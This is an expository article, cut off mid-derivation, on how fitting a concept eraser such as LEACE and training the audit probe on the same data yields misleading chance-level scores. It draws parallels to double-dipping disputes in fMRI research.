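# Double dipping in concept erasure: when one dataset fits the eraser and trains the probe that checks it

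## What an eraser, a probe and a circular check are

Concept erasure removes one attribute, such as a person's gender, from a machine-learning model's internal representations while changing the rest as little as possible. Researchers use it for fairness (a program that sorts job applicants should not act on gender), for privacy (a hospital may want to share processed X-rays without disclosing past treatment) and for interpretability, where they delete a concept and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. All of these uses require a check that the attribute is gone. Researchers usually train a classifier to recover the attribute from the altered representations and hope it does no better than guessing. But if the classifier is trained on the same examples used to fit the eraser, it can score at chance because of how the eraser works, even when the attribute can still be recovered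 from new examples.

### Biographies, vectors and probes

The running example is the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short English biographies collected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The biographies cover 28 occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The opening sentence names the person's occupation, so the task is to predict it from the text that follows. The researchers inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, and they warn that a binary label is a simplification that erases people who do not fit it. The label does give an attribute with two values, the case this subject mostly deals with. Here, Z = 1 denotes a woman's biography and Z = 0 a man's.

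A model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers also called a representation or embedding. In one version of the occupation classifier, De-Arteaga and colleagues averaged ready-made vectors for the words in a biography. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, processes the whole text and, in its smaller version, summarises it in 768 numbers, so each biography becomes a point in a space with 768 dimensions. The points for women's biographies and the points for men's form two clouds that overlap heavily but have different centres.

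Deleting gendered words from a text leaves some information about gender, because other words carry it too. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "mr", with little loss of overall accuracy. But the classifiers still recognised the occupation at different rates for women and men in the same job, and the differences still correlated with the occupation's gender balance. Erasure therefore works on the vector instead of the text.

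A probe is a classifier trained on representations to predict the attribute. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, and predicts "woman" when the sum is high enough. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ using labelled examples. Nonlinear probes, often small neural networks, can also detect curved patterns that no weighted sum captures.

Accuracy is awkward for scoring a probe because its chance level depends on the mix of classes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, treat a gender accuracy of around 56% on the biographies as roughly random. Many audits therefore use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman's biography a higher score than a randomly chosen man's, with a tie counting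 as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5, whatever the share of women. A probe that gives every biography the same score ties on every pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### What an eraser does

A concept eraser is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that changes representations so that the attribute is harder to predict from them. The examples used to estimate it are its fitting sample. Mean projection is the easiest eraser to follow by hand. Average the women's vectors in the fitting sample, average the men's, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $\hat\delta$. Then flatten every vector along that direction:

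$$r(x) = x - \frac{\hat\delta^\top x}{\hat\delta^\top \hat\delta}\,\hat\delta$$

Applying the formula to $\hat\delta$ itself gives zero, so the two averages now coincide. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that this single projection stopped linear classifiers about as well as the older iterative method and kept the rest of the space more stable.

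That older method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats on what remains until no new classifier beats guessing. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure; Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the part that correlates with the attribute, then undoes the rescaling. Like mean projection, it makes the class averages equal, but it does so with the smallest mean squared change possible for an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). On BERT vectors of the biographies, removing gender with LEACE reduced an occupation classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Nonlinear erasers are meant to make representations statistically independent of the attribute,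 which would remove nonlinear patterns as well as linear ones. A recent example is the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues.

An eraser's success can be judged by guardedness, which *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines as the inability of a specific family of classifiers to predict the concept from the erased representations. Belrose and colleagues make this condition precise for linear predictors. A representation has linear guardedness when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and the convex losses include the logistic loss, which most linear probes minimise. A constant guess ignores the biography. For example, if 45% of the people are women, it gives each person a 45% probability of being a woman.

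That sounds impossible to verify, since there are infinitely many linear predictors and infinitely many convex losses. Belrose and colleagues prove that it comes down to one comparison. Linear guardedness holds exactly when the classes have equal means:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid Z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[r(X) \mid Z = 0]$$

This condition is narrower than "no trace of gender". When Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy in predicting gender bias fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal means also don't force every weighted sum to an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if every man scores 0, nine in ten women score 1 and the tenth scores −9, both groups average zero but the AUROC is 0.9. This is possible because equal means rule out an advantage in expected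 convex loss, whereas AUROC measures ranking.

### One score, two claims

The audit is the whole check, from training a probe on erased data to scoring it on test data. Suppose an audit of the erased biographies gives an AUROC of 0.5 for gender. This could mean that the attribute is gone from this sample, so that no probe of the kind tested can separate the women from the men in these biographies. It could also mean that the attribute cannot be read from new examples, which are biographies from the same source that were not used to fit the eraser. People often move from the first claim to the second without noticing, because the same number appears to support both.

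*Null It Out* defines guardedness for a given set of vectors, which is a sample, while *LEACE* defines it for random vectors, and so for the whole population the sample came from. The LEACE formula needs the population's means and covariances, which are unknown, so users estimate them from the fitting sample. As He and colleagues point out, guardedness then holds on that sample "but not automatically on unseen data". Simai and colleagues similarly warn that the theorems for their nonlinear method describe a population, while training optimises finite-sample estimates and may not reach the ideal conditions.

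A two-dimensional example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the women's average lies due east of the men's in the population, but slightly north of east in a finite sample, by chance. Mean projection removes the component of the data along the direction estimated from the sample, so the sample averages now match exactly. Because that direction is slightly off, a small gap remains between the population averages, pointing roughly south. The gap between the classes' population means after applying an eraser fitted on a finite sample is called the residual mean difference. With 768 dimensions, there are 767 independent ways for the estimated direction to be slightly off, and the errors add up.

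Whether the residual matters depends on how the eraser is used. An employer who fits an eraser on this year's applicants and runs it on next year's needs the erasure to hold on new examples. An archive that erases a concept from a fixed collection before publishing it may only need the erasure to hold on that collection, at least against linear probes.

A probe's failure on its own training data can be informative. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) evaluate their nonlinear eraser partly by the *training* accuracy of a neural network with five hidden layers. A network that flexible can usually memorise its training examples, so they read training accuracy near chance as evidence that the two groups' points now overlap. That seems a fair argument about the sample, but it does not show whether the groups overlap on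 new examples. The argument does not work for a linear probe on the sample used to fit LEACE or mean projection, because equal class means guarantee the probe's failure before anyone trains it.

### Three roles for the data

An audit needs data to fit the eraser, train the probe and test the probe. The table shows four ways these uses of the data can overlap, where A, B and C are parts that share no examples. In cross-validation, the data is split into several folds, and the probe is trained on all but one and tested on the one left out, repeating until each fold has been used for testing.

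| Arrangement | Fits the eraser | Trains the probe | Tests the probe | What a linear probe at chance supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set for everything | A | A | A | The eraser met its own constraint on A |
| Shared training data, separate test set | A | A | C | Again only the constraint on A; nothing about leakage in C |
| Eraser fitted on everything, probe cross-validated | All folds | All folds but one | The fold left out | At most a claim about this collection, not about new examples |
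| All disjoint (three-way split) | A | B | C | A probe of this kind, with this much training data, cannot read the attribute from new examples |

Fitting the eraser and training the probe on the same data, then testing the probe on a separate set, is the arrangement most likely to fool a careful person, because it includes the held-out test set that introductory machine learning courses teach people to use. It is also the easiest to set up. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the biographies into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, and somebody who fits an eraser on the training part will naturally train the probe there too. A same-data probe is one trained on the sample used to fit the eraser, regardless of where it is tested.

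After LEACE, the women's and men's averages in the training part are identical, so the best a linear probe can do on that data is to ignore the vectors and give every biography the same score. It then gives every test biography the same score too, and the AUROC is 0.5. Although the test data are new, the AUROC would be 0.5 even if they still had a sizeable gap between women and men, or if the analyst had forgotten to apply the eraser to them, because the probe could not learn that gap from the erased training data.

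A held-out test set alone does not remove the circularity, because the probe's training data matter too. Analysts usually hold data out because a classifier may memorise quirks of its training examples and score too *high* when tested on them. In a circular erasure audit, the probe scores too *low*, which is the result the analyst hoped for, because the eraser removes the concept more completely from the probe's training examples than from other data. The audit needs a fresh probe, trained on erased examples from outside the fitting sample. If a mean difference remains after erasure, those examples contain it, and the probe can learn its direction and use it to classify the test set.

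Cross-validating the probe does not help if the eraser was fitted on all the data, because that data includes every test fold. It can also push the AUROC below 0.5. After erasure, the class averages match over the whole dataset, so any gap between them in the training folds must appear reversed in the held-out fold.

With three disjoint parts, the score measures performance on new examples, but only for the probe that produced it. He and colleagues note that a held-out probe "does not establish guardedness on new data", since a stronger probe, or the same probe trained on more examples, might still detect the concept. The parts must also be disjoint in the right unit, which may be the person rather than the image or text. He and colleagues keep all images of one person on the same side of each split. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed likely duplicates from the biographies by matching name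 and occupation. Otherwise, two copies of one person's text could have ended up in different parts.

Circular analysis, or double dipping, means using the same data to make an analysis choice and to judge its result, which partly fixes the result in advance. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, give an example from neuroscience. A manipulation has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by how active they were at the start. The quiet neurons then seem to become more active and the busy ones less active. Noise alone would produce this pattern, because extreme first readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. In an erasure audit, reusing the data makes an effect disappear rather than creating one. Makin and Orban de Xivry propose checking whether the selection criteria bias the measure in favour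 of the hypothesis, and this test covers both cases. In the audit, the hypothesis is that the attribute has gone, and the eraser's fitting sample is biased towards that hypothesis by construction. Their most direct remedy is to judge the result on a different dataset or a different part of the same one.

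## Brain imaging: selecting and testing on the same scans

The best-known dispute over double dipping concerned functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A scanner typically records it in around 100,000 small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers usually pick the voxels that respond to the experiment and study those in detail. This becomes a problem when they use the same scans to pick the voxels and to measure the effect.

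### Decoding random numbers

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem using an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects. In one task they judged whether the object was animate, and in the other whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell the object's category and the person's task from activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects.

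They first used all the scans to choose voxels, keeping any voxel whose response differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. Then they split the scans in what looks like the proper way, training a classifier on odd-numbered runs and testing it on even-numbered runs (a run is one continuous stretch of scanning). For each pair of conditions, the classifier compared a test pattern with the two average patterns from the training runs and picked the more similar one. It identified both the category and the task more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

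The researchers then replaced the scans with random numbers, repeated the analysis and got equivalent accuracies. Random numbers contain no information about categories or tasks, so the apparent effect came entirely from the choice of voxels. Among thousands of noisy voxels, some will by chance have higher values for the same condition in both the odd and even runs. Selecting voxels on all the data keeps these, so the patterns the classifier learns from them in the odd runs also hold in the even runs.

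When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels independently of the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the category dropped to about 75% and stayed significant. The original category finding was therefore real but exaggerated, and the task finding had no support left. Using separate test runs had not prevented the bias, because the test data had already influenced the choice of voxels.

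Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed every fMRI study that five leading journals published in 2008. Of the 134 papers, 57 (42%) contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and measurement without ensuring independence. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The count includes any paper with such an analysis, even if its main claim did not depend on it, and the researchers could not measure how large each distortion was, so the 57 papers were not necessarily wrong.

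### Correlations above the ceiling

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) began with correlations that seemed too high. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the brain's response to angry speech.

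Their suspicion rested on an old result from the theory of psychological testing. The reliability of a measure is how well it agrees with itself when someone repeats it, and unreliable measures weaken any correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

Vul and colleagues judged that the reliability of personality and emotion scales seldom exceeds 0.8, and that of fMRI measures seldom exceeds 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship would then give an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.75 (they give it as 0.74). A small study can exceed that value by chance, but many of the 274 significant correlations they collected from 55 articles were above it.

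They asked the researchers behind all 55 articles how they had chosen their voxels, and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed each voxel's correlation with the behavioural measure, kept the voxels where it was high, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. A voxel can pass this filter because its true correlation is high or because noise pushed it up, so the reported figure includes both effects.

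Several replies appeared in the same journal issue. The bluntest was *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), whose title plays on the one under which Vul and colleagues first circulated their article. It argued that a whole-brain search for correlations is a valid single-step procedure that tests every voxel, and that the published correlation only describes a voxel that passed. Nichols and Poline (2009), in their commentary on *Puzzlingly High Correlations*, objected that Vul and colleagues had wrongly cast suspicion on the confirmatory inference methods that underlie neuroimaging statistics.

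The defence depends on correction for multiple tests. With 100,000 voxels and a threshold of p < 0.05, about 5,000 would pass by chance. A corrected threshold keeps the probability of even one false detection in the whole brain below 5%. A voxel that passes is therefore good evidence that some correlation exists, however the researcher found it, but poor evidence of how strong it is. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that many published correlations were grossly inflated but blamed mainly the combination of small samples and strict thresholds. The same threshold does inflate estimates more in a small sample. With 13 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.80 to be significant at p < 0.001, so any voxel that passes will show a value above Vul and colleagues' ceiling. With 100 participants, it only has to reach about 0.32. Tightening the threshold reduces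 false detections but further inflates the estimates that pass.

The replies seem right about detection, but correction does not prevent bias in a second test on the selected voxels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated this case. They placed a block of 100 active voxels in a volume of 18,000 and made it respond equally to conditions A and B, and not at all to C or D. They searched for the block by comparing A with D at a properly corrected threshold, and found the right region. Then they compared A with B in the selected voxels. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at p < 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations, four times as often as it should have been. Voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected when noise had raised their response to A, so A seemed stronger than B. Selecting the region with independent data removed this bias.

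### A balance that breaks when the data are split

An eraser subtracts something from the data rather than selecting part of it. Brain imaging has a close parallel, because researchers often want to rule out a confound, a variable that varies with the one they are decoding and also affects the scans. If people always see condition A before condition B, a difference between the scans could come from the order alone. The classical remedy is counterbalancing, which presents A first in half the runs and B first in the other half.

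Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Same Analysis Approach* that this remedy can fail badly under cross-validation. In their example, the measured signal is 10 in the first trial of every run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. The signal depends only on trial order and does not differ between conditions A and B.

| Run | Order | Reading for A | Reading for B |
|---|---|---|---|
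| 1 | A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, then A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, then A | 20 | 10 |

Over the four runs both conditions average 15, and a t-test correctly shows no difference between them. Suppose we train a classifier on three runs and test it on the fourth. Without run 1, the readings for A are 10, 20 and 20 (average 16.7) and those for B are 20, 10 and 10 (average 13.3), so the classifier learns that A gives higher readings. In run 1 A gives the lower reading, so the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%.

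Görgen and colleagues recall an even simpler case, from Ron Kohavi in 1995, that involves no measurements. A dataset has equal numbers of two classes, and a classifier predicts the class of one left-out example by guessing the more common class among the rest. Leaving out the example puts its class in the minority, so the guess is always wrong.

More participants or more runs would not fix the order problem, though more data points within each run would help. The bias is usually milder in real experiments than in the example, but it can still hide a true effect. It is also hard to diagnose. A researcher puzzled by the score might check whether reaction times differ between the conditions. If reaction times also depend only on order, a t-test will find no difference, and the researcher will wrongly rule them out as an explanation.

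Görgen and colleagues therefore recommend running the *same* cross-validated analysis on inputs for which the correct result is known in advance. In the example, the classifier scores 100% when given the condition labels themselves, as it should. It scores 50% when given the run number, and about 50% on average when given random numbers. But it scores 0% when given each trial's position in its run, which identifies trial order as the source of the problem. This check needs no scans, so a researcher can do it before collecting any.

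They also tried two repairs. Choosing the order at random in each run gives an average accuracy of 50% over many experiments, but no single experiment of this size scores 50%. Three in eight score 0%, half score 75% and one in eight scores 100%. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, works better because it balances both the training and test parts, and every experiment then scores exactly 50%.

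Fitting an eraser on all the data and then cross-validating a probe causes the same problem, because averages that match across the whole dataset may not match within each fold.

### Subtracting brain size

When researchers cannot balance a confound in advance, they can subtract its estimated effect from the scans, a method called confound regression. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested it by asking whether a classifier can tell men's brains from women's by anything other than size. Men have on average about 15% more volume inside the skull, so a classifier could do well on size alone, and its accuracy would not be evidence of local differences.

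They used scans of 217 people, 122 women and 95 men. One set of maps measured grey matter in 412,473 voxels, and another measured properties of white matter in 128,340. Brain size correlated with gender at 0.59 when estimated from grey matter and at 0.65 when estimated from white matter. They scored their classifiers with F1, which combines how many members of a class the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Chance was 0.5 in their set-up. Brain size alone, a single number per person, predicted gender with an F1 of 0.81 (grey matter) or 0.78 (white matter). Classifiers trained on the uncorrected maps all scored significantly above chance.

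To remove brain size, Snoek and colleagues fitted a straight line at each voxel that predicts its value from brain size, then kept only what the line failed to predict. Write $X$ for the table of scans, with one row per person and one column per voxel, and $C$ for a table holding each person's brain size and a column of ones. Then

$$\hat\beta = (C^\top C)^{-1} C^\top X, \qquad X_{\text{corrected}} = X - C\hat\beta$$

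If the confound has only two values, confound regression amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members. This makes the group averages equal, so the method works as a concept eraser. Unlike LEACE and mean projection, however, it needs the confound's value for every new scan.

Snoek and colleagues compared two ways of estimating $\hat\beta$. In whole-dataset regression, they estimated it once from all 217 people, corrected everyone's scans, and then ran ten-fold cross-validation. In foldwise regression, they re-estimated it from the training folds in each round of cross-validation and used that estimate to correct both the training and test scans.

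Whole-dataset regression lowered the scores sharply, to significantly below chance in every analysis of the white matter maps and in some analyses of the grey matter maps. A researcher who trusted such a score would conclude that nothing distinguishes the brains once size is controlled for. The journal version of *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019) reports that with foldwise regression the negative bias disappeared and performance was plausible and above chance. Both analyses used the same scans, so the apparent absence of local differences came from doing the regression before splitting the data into folds.

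Even if no voxel is related to gender, the correlations between voxels and gender in a finite sample scatter around zero, with a spread of about $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for $N$ people. Snoek and colleagues found in simulations that accuracy tends to fall below chance when the spread is narrower than this. They explain that whole-dataset regression narrows it because subtracting a variable that resembles gender also removes some of the accidental correlation with gender. For unrelated voxels and a confound that correlates with the target at $r$, the spread is multiplied by about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At $r = 0.65$, the figure for white matter, it shrinks by roughly a quarter.

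The bias in the simulations grew with the number of voxels and with the correlation between confound and target. As that correlation approaches 1, subtracting the confound amounts to subtracting the target, and the factor goes to zero. In an erasure audit the correlation is 1, because the probe is trained to predict the same attribute that the eraser removed. If whole-dataset fitting can push scores below chance at a correlation of 0.65, it should be at least as dangerous in an audit.

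Other data provide some support for the advantage of foldwise fitting. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* decoded sex from resting-state fMRI scans while removing the effects of brain size and age. Both versions of confound removal reduced performance, and the foldwise version gave estimates closer to the classifiers' performance on separate data. However, when the separate data differed from the original data in scans and confounds, the four removal procedures tested gave mixed results.

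### Which way the error points

Reusing data can also raise a score, as happened in the same study of brain size. Besides regression, Snoek and colleagues tried discarding people until brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender. This left 117 people for the analysis of grey matter and 131 for white matter. Many classifiers then did better, especially on grey matter, although having much less data and no help from brain size should have made them worse. The procedure had disproportionately discarded people whom a classifier would get wrong. In a simulated dataset that the researchers picked because it showed the effect clearly, the classifier misjudged 75% of the discarded cases and 20% of the remaining ones.

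So two corrections for the same confound, applied to the same people, produced opposite errors because they treated the chance patterns in every finite sample differently. Choosing the most responsive voxels keeps the chance patterns that resemble an effect, so measuring the effect on the same data makes it look larger than it is. Discarding the people who are hard to classify has a similar result. Regression removes chance patterns along with real ones, so a classifier that sees only the corrected data finds too little information. Circular erasure therefore makes leftover information look smaller than it is.

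This difference also limits how far the remedy from brain imaging carries over. Foldwise regression uses the training folds both to compute $\hat\beta$ and to train the classifier. That is acceptable when the regression removes brain size and the classifier predicts gender, because the training scans can still differ by gender in other ways. But if someone wanted to check whether brain size itself had been removed, a linear model trained on the corrected training folds would be a same-data probe. It would score at chance however much information about size remained in the test scans. Foldwise fitting would replace the below-chance scores with a chance score that looks ordinary, so this check would still need a fresh probe.

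Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results", because it brings the data into line with what the researcher hoped to find. Double dipping does the same in erasure, where the researcher hopes for a low score, but there it is harder to catch. A neuroscientist who hopes to decode gender and gets a score below chance knows that something has gone wrong and looks for the cause. Someone who has erased gender from biographies expects a score near 0.5 and may take a slightly lower one as a sign of thorough erasure. The danger is that the owner of the data then stops checking and releases the vectors or deploys the model, when a classifier trained on fresh examples could still recover the attribute.

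## LEACE on its own fitting sample: why the probe must fail

A linear probe trained on the same sample used to fit LEACE must score at chance, and the proof takes a few lines. The same mathematics can be used to estimate how much a fresh probe could still find, and it explains why cross-validation can push the score well below chance.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Write $\mu$ for the average of all the vectors, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the women's and men's averages. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each entry of the vector varies and how each pair of entries varies together. For an attribute with two values, the formula in *LEACE* is

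$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = \Sigma^{-1/2}$$

where $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the direction $W(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ and $W^{+}$ undoes $W$.

The calculation runs from right to left. Subtracting $\mu$ and multiplying by $W$ whitens the data, so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. $P$ then picks out the part along the difference between the class averages, $W^{+}$ converts that part back to the original units, and the formula subtracts the result from $x$.

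Whitening keeps the edit small. *LEACE* shows this with four points in two dimensions. Two of them, (1, 2) and (−1, 0), belong to one class, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) belong to the other. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they differ only in the second coordinate. Mean projection sets that coordinate to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first coordinate, which helps predict the second but contains no information about the class. This also makes the averages equal, but with a mean squared change of only 1.

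Both maps work because they send the difference between the class averages to zero. *LEACE* proves that an affine map achieves linear guardedness exactly when it does this. The map's effect on other directions changes how much it distorts the data, but not whether it guards the attribute.

### Why equal averages leave nothing to learn

Take any linear probe $s(x) = w^\top x + b$ and any loss $\ell(s, z)$ that is convex in the score. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function over several values is at least as large as the function at their average. So replacing every woman's score with the women's average score, and every man's with the men's average, cannot increase the expected loss. If $X$ now stands for the erased vectors, whose class averages both equal $\mu$, then

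$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s(X), Z)] \;\ge\; \sum_{z} \Pr(Z = z)\, \ell\big(\mathbb{E}[s(X) \mid Z = z],\, z\big) \;=\; \sum_{z} \Pr(Z = z)\, \ell\big(w^\top \mu + b,\, z\big)$$

The equality holds because a linear probe's average score in a class is its score on the class's average vector, and both classes have the same average vector, $\mu$. The right-hand side is the loss from giving every biography the score $w^\top \mu + b$. Therefore, no linear probe can have a lower loss than the best constant score.

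The converse is also true, and logistic regression shows why. The probe starts with zero weights and an offset that gives every biography the same probability $p$ of being a woman's, where $p$ is the share of women. The slope of the expected loss with respect to the weights is then $p(\mu - \mu_1)$, where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\mu_1$ is the women's average. If the two averages differ, a small step lowers the loss, but if they are equal, training leaves the probe unchanged.

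### The fitting sample as its own population

The proof holds for a population of any size. A sample of $n$ biographies defines a distribution in which each biography has probability $1/n$. Expectations under this distribution are sample averages, so a probe's expected loss is its training loss. LEACE computed from the sample's averages and covariances is the exact LEACE map for this distribution. Therefore, by the theorem, no linear probe can achieve a lower training loss on the erased fitting sample than the best constant guess.

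For a strictly convex loss such as the logistic loss, He and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the best probe gives every fitting example the same score. Jensen's inequality is strict for such a loss unless all scores within each class are identical, and the two classes have the same average score. Software usually also penalizes large weights, which leaves $w = 0$ as the only solution. The probe then has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test set, and an accuracy of 50% if the classes are balanced.

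The proof still applies after routine adjustments, such as standardising the erased vectors before training or weighting the two classes equally in the loss, because both leave the class averages equal.

A usage example from EleutherAI, the research group that published the LEACE software, fits the eraser and the probe to the same data. The code generates 2,048 artificial vectors with 128 dimensions and fits a logistic regression, which learns something about the label. It then erases the label from the vectors and fits a second logistic regression to them, under the comment "But learns nothing after". The comment is correct, and the example is a reasonable test of whether the software implements the formula. But anyone who uses it to audit their own data will get the same result even if the attribute is still easy to predict from new examples.

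### Accuracy, cut-offs and curved patterns

The theorem concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not one, because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. In the earlier example, every man scores 0, nine in ten women score 1 and the tenth scores −9. A cut-off at 0.5 classifies all the men and 90% of the women correctly, which is 95% accuracy in a balanced sample.

The example also shows that linear guardedness guarantees only a limited kind of fairness. *LEACE* proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to a form of statistical parity in which every linear score has the same average in both groups. But an employer who interviews everyone above a cut-off cares about the proportion who pass, and in this example 90% of the women pass and none of the men do.

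Differences in spread can have a similar effect. *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction across the human ventral visual pathway*, an fMRI study, warns that a linear classifier can tell two conditions apart even if their average patterns are identical, because the noise may be correlated across voxels differently in each condition. For example, suppose men's and women's scores are both normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the men and 3 for the women. A classifier that labels everyone above 1.5 a woman is right about 93% of the men and 31% of the women, or 62% overall.

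A logistic probe trained on the fitting sample will miss all of this, because it minimises a convex loss and ends up constant. A method that picks weights by counting errors could find such cut-offs. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is a borderline case, convex but not strictly convex. With balanced classes, many sets of small weights give exactly the same hinge loss as the constant guess, and without a penalty on the weights, the software could return any of them.

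The proof does not apply to a neural network either, since a network's average score is not generally its score for the average vector. A network can learn that one class is more spread out than the other, so its performance on the fitting sample is not fixed in advance. But it can't learn a difference in class means that its training data lack. If new examples contain such a difference, a network trained on the fitting sample is likely to understate how much they reveal about the class.

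### What the eraser leaves in the population

To estimate what a fresh probe could find, we assume that both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and that the fitting sample contains equal numbers of each. We use coordinates in which every direction has variance 1 within a class. In these coordinates, $\delta$ is the true difference between the class averages and $D$ is its length, so $D = 2$ means that the averages are two standard deviations apart.

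With $n/2$ examples in each class, each class average has a sampling variance of $2/n$ per dimension. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the estimated difference is

$$\hat\delta = \delta + \xi, \qquad \text{where } \xi \text{ has variance } \frac{4}{n} \text{ in each dimension}$$

The error in any one dimension is tiny. Over $d$ dimensions, however, the squared length of $\xi$ comes to about $e = 4d/n$.

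The eraser sends $\hat\delta$ to zero. Since $\delta = \hat\delta - \xi$, what survives of the true difference consists entirely of estimation error. To find its length, note that a random vector in hundreds of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. So $\delta$ and $\xi$ form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and $\hat\delta$ has squared length of about $D^2 + e$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $\hat\delta$, then $\sin^2\theta \approx e/(D^2 + e)$. Projecting out $\hat\delta$ leaves the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to it, so the residual mean difference $R$ satisfies

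$$R^2 = D^2 \sin^2\theta \approx \frac{D^2 e}{D^2 + e}$$

If the attribute is strong, so that $D^2$ is much larger than $e$, the residual is about $e$ and hardly depends on how well the classes were separated to begin with. He and colleagues derive this case in an appendix, as an order-of-magnitude argument. Their squared residual is

$$\frac{d - 1}{n\,p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of positive examples. For balanced classes this is $4(d-1)/n$, which matches $e$ except for the one deleted dimension. Their version also shows the cost of imbalance. If only one example in ten is positive, the squared residual is 2.8 times as large as in a balanced sample of the same size.

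If the attribute is weak, the eraser mostly misses it. With $D = 0.3$, $d = 768$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $e$ is 0.31 while $D^2$ is 0.09, so noise dominates the estimated direction and 77% of the squared difference survives. This may do little harm, since a weak attribute is harder to find. But the same-data probe would still score at chance, which would make an almost useless eraser look perfect.

The calculation uses an orthogonal projection, as mean projection does, but it also applies to LEACE. He and colleagues note that if two projections delete the same direction, an unregularised linear model retrained on the output of either one makes the same predictions. The best linear probe therefore performs the same after LEACE as after mean projection when both use the same sample.

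Another version of LEACE applies when the label of every new example is known. It works like confound regression, with the label as the confound, and for two classes it shifts the groups towards each other by the estimated difference $\hat\delta$. On new data the remaining difference is $\delta - \hat\delta = -\xi$, whose squared length is $e$ however weak the attribute was. With $D = 0.3$ as above, the squared difference would rise from 0.09 to 0.31. Erasure would then make gender easier to read from new examples, while a linear probe trained on the fitting sample would still fail to detect it.

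### Four audits of the same eraser

The next figures are illustrative, calculated under these Gaussian assumptions rather than measured. They use 768 dimensions, as in the smaller BERT, a fitting sample of 10,000 and a true difference of $D = 2$. Before erasure, the best linear probe is right $\Phi(D/2) = \Phi(1)$, or 84%, of the time, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

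With these values, $e$ is 0.307 and $R^2$ is 0.285, so the class centres remain about 0.53 standard deviations apart in the population. A linear probe with unlimited training data would classify $\Phi(R/2)$, or 61%, of new examples correctly. Its AUROC would be about 0.65, matching the result of the appendix formula of He and colleagues. They treat their figure only as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker has to estimate the direction of the residual from limited data.

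A mean-difference probe makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. The probe averages the women's vectors and the men's vectors in its own training set, uses the difference as its weights, and puts the cut-off midway between the two averages. With $m$ fresh training examples, its estimate of the residual has a squared error of about $4d/m$. Its accuracy on new examples is then approximately

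$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{R^2}{2\sqrt{R^2 + 4d/m}}\right)$$

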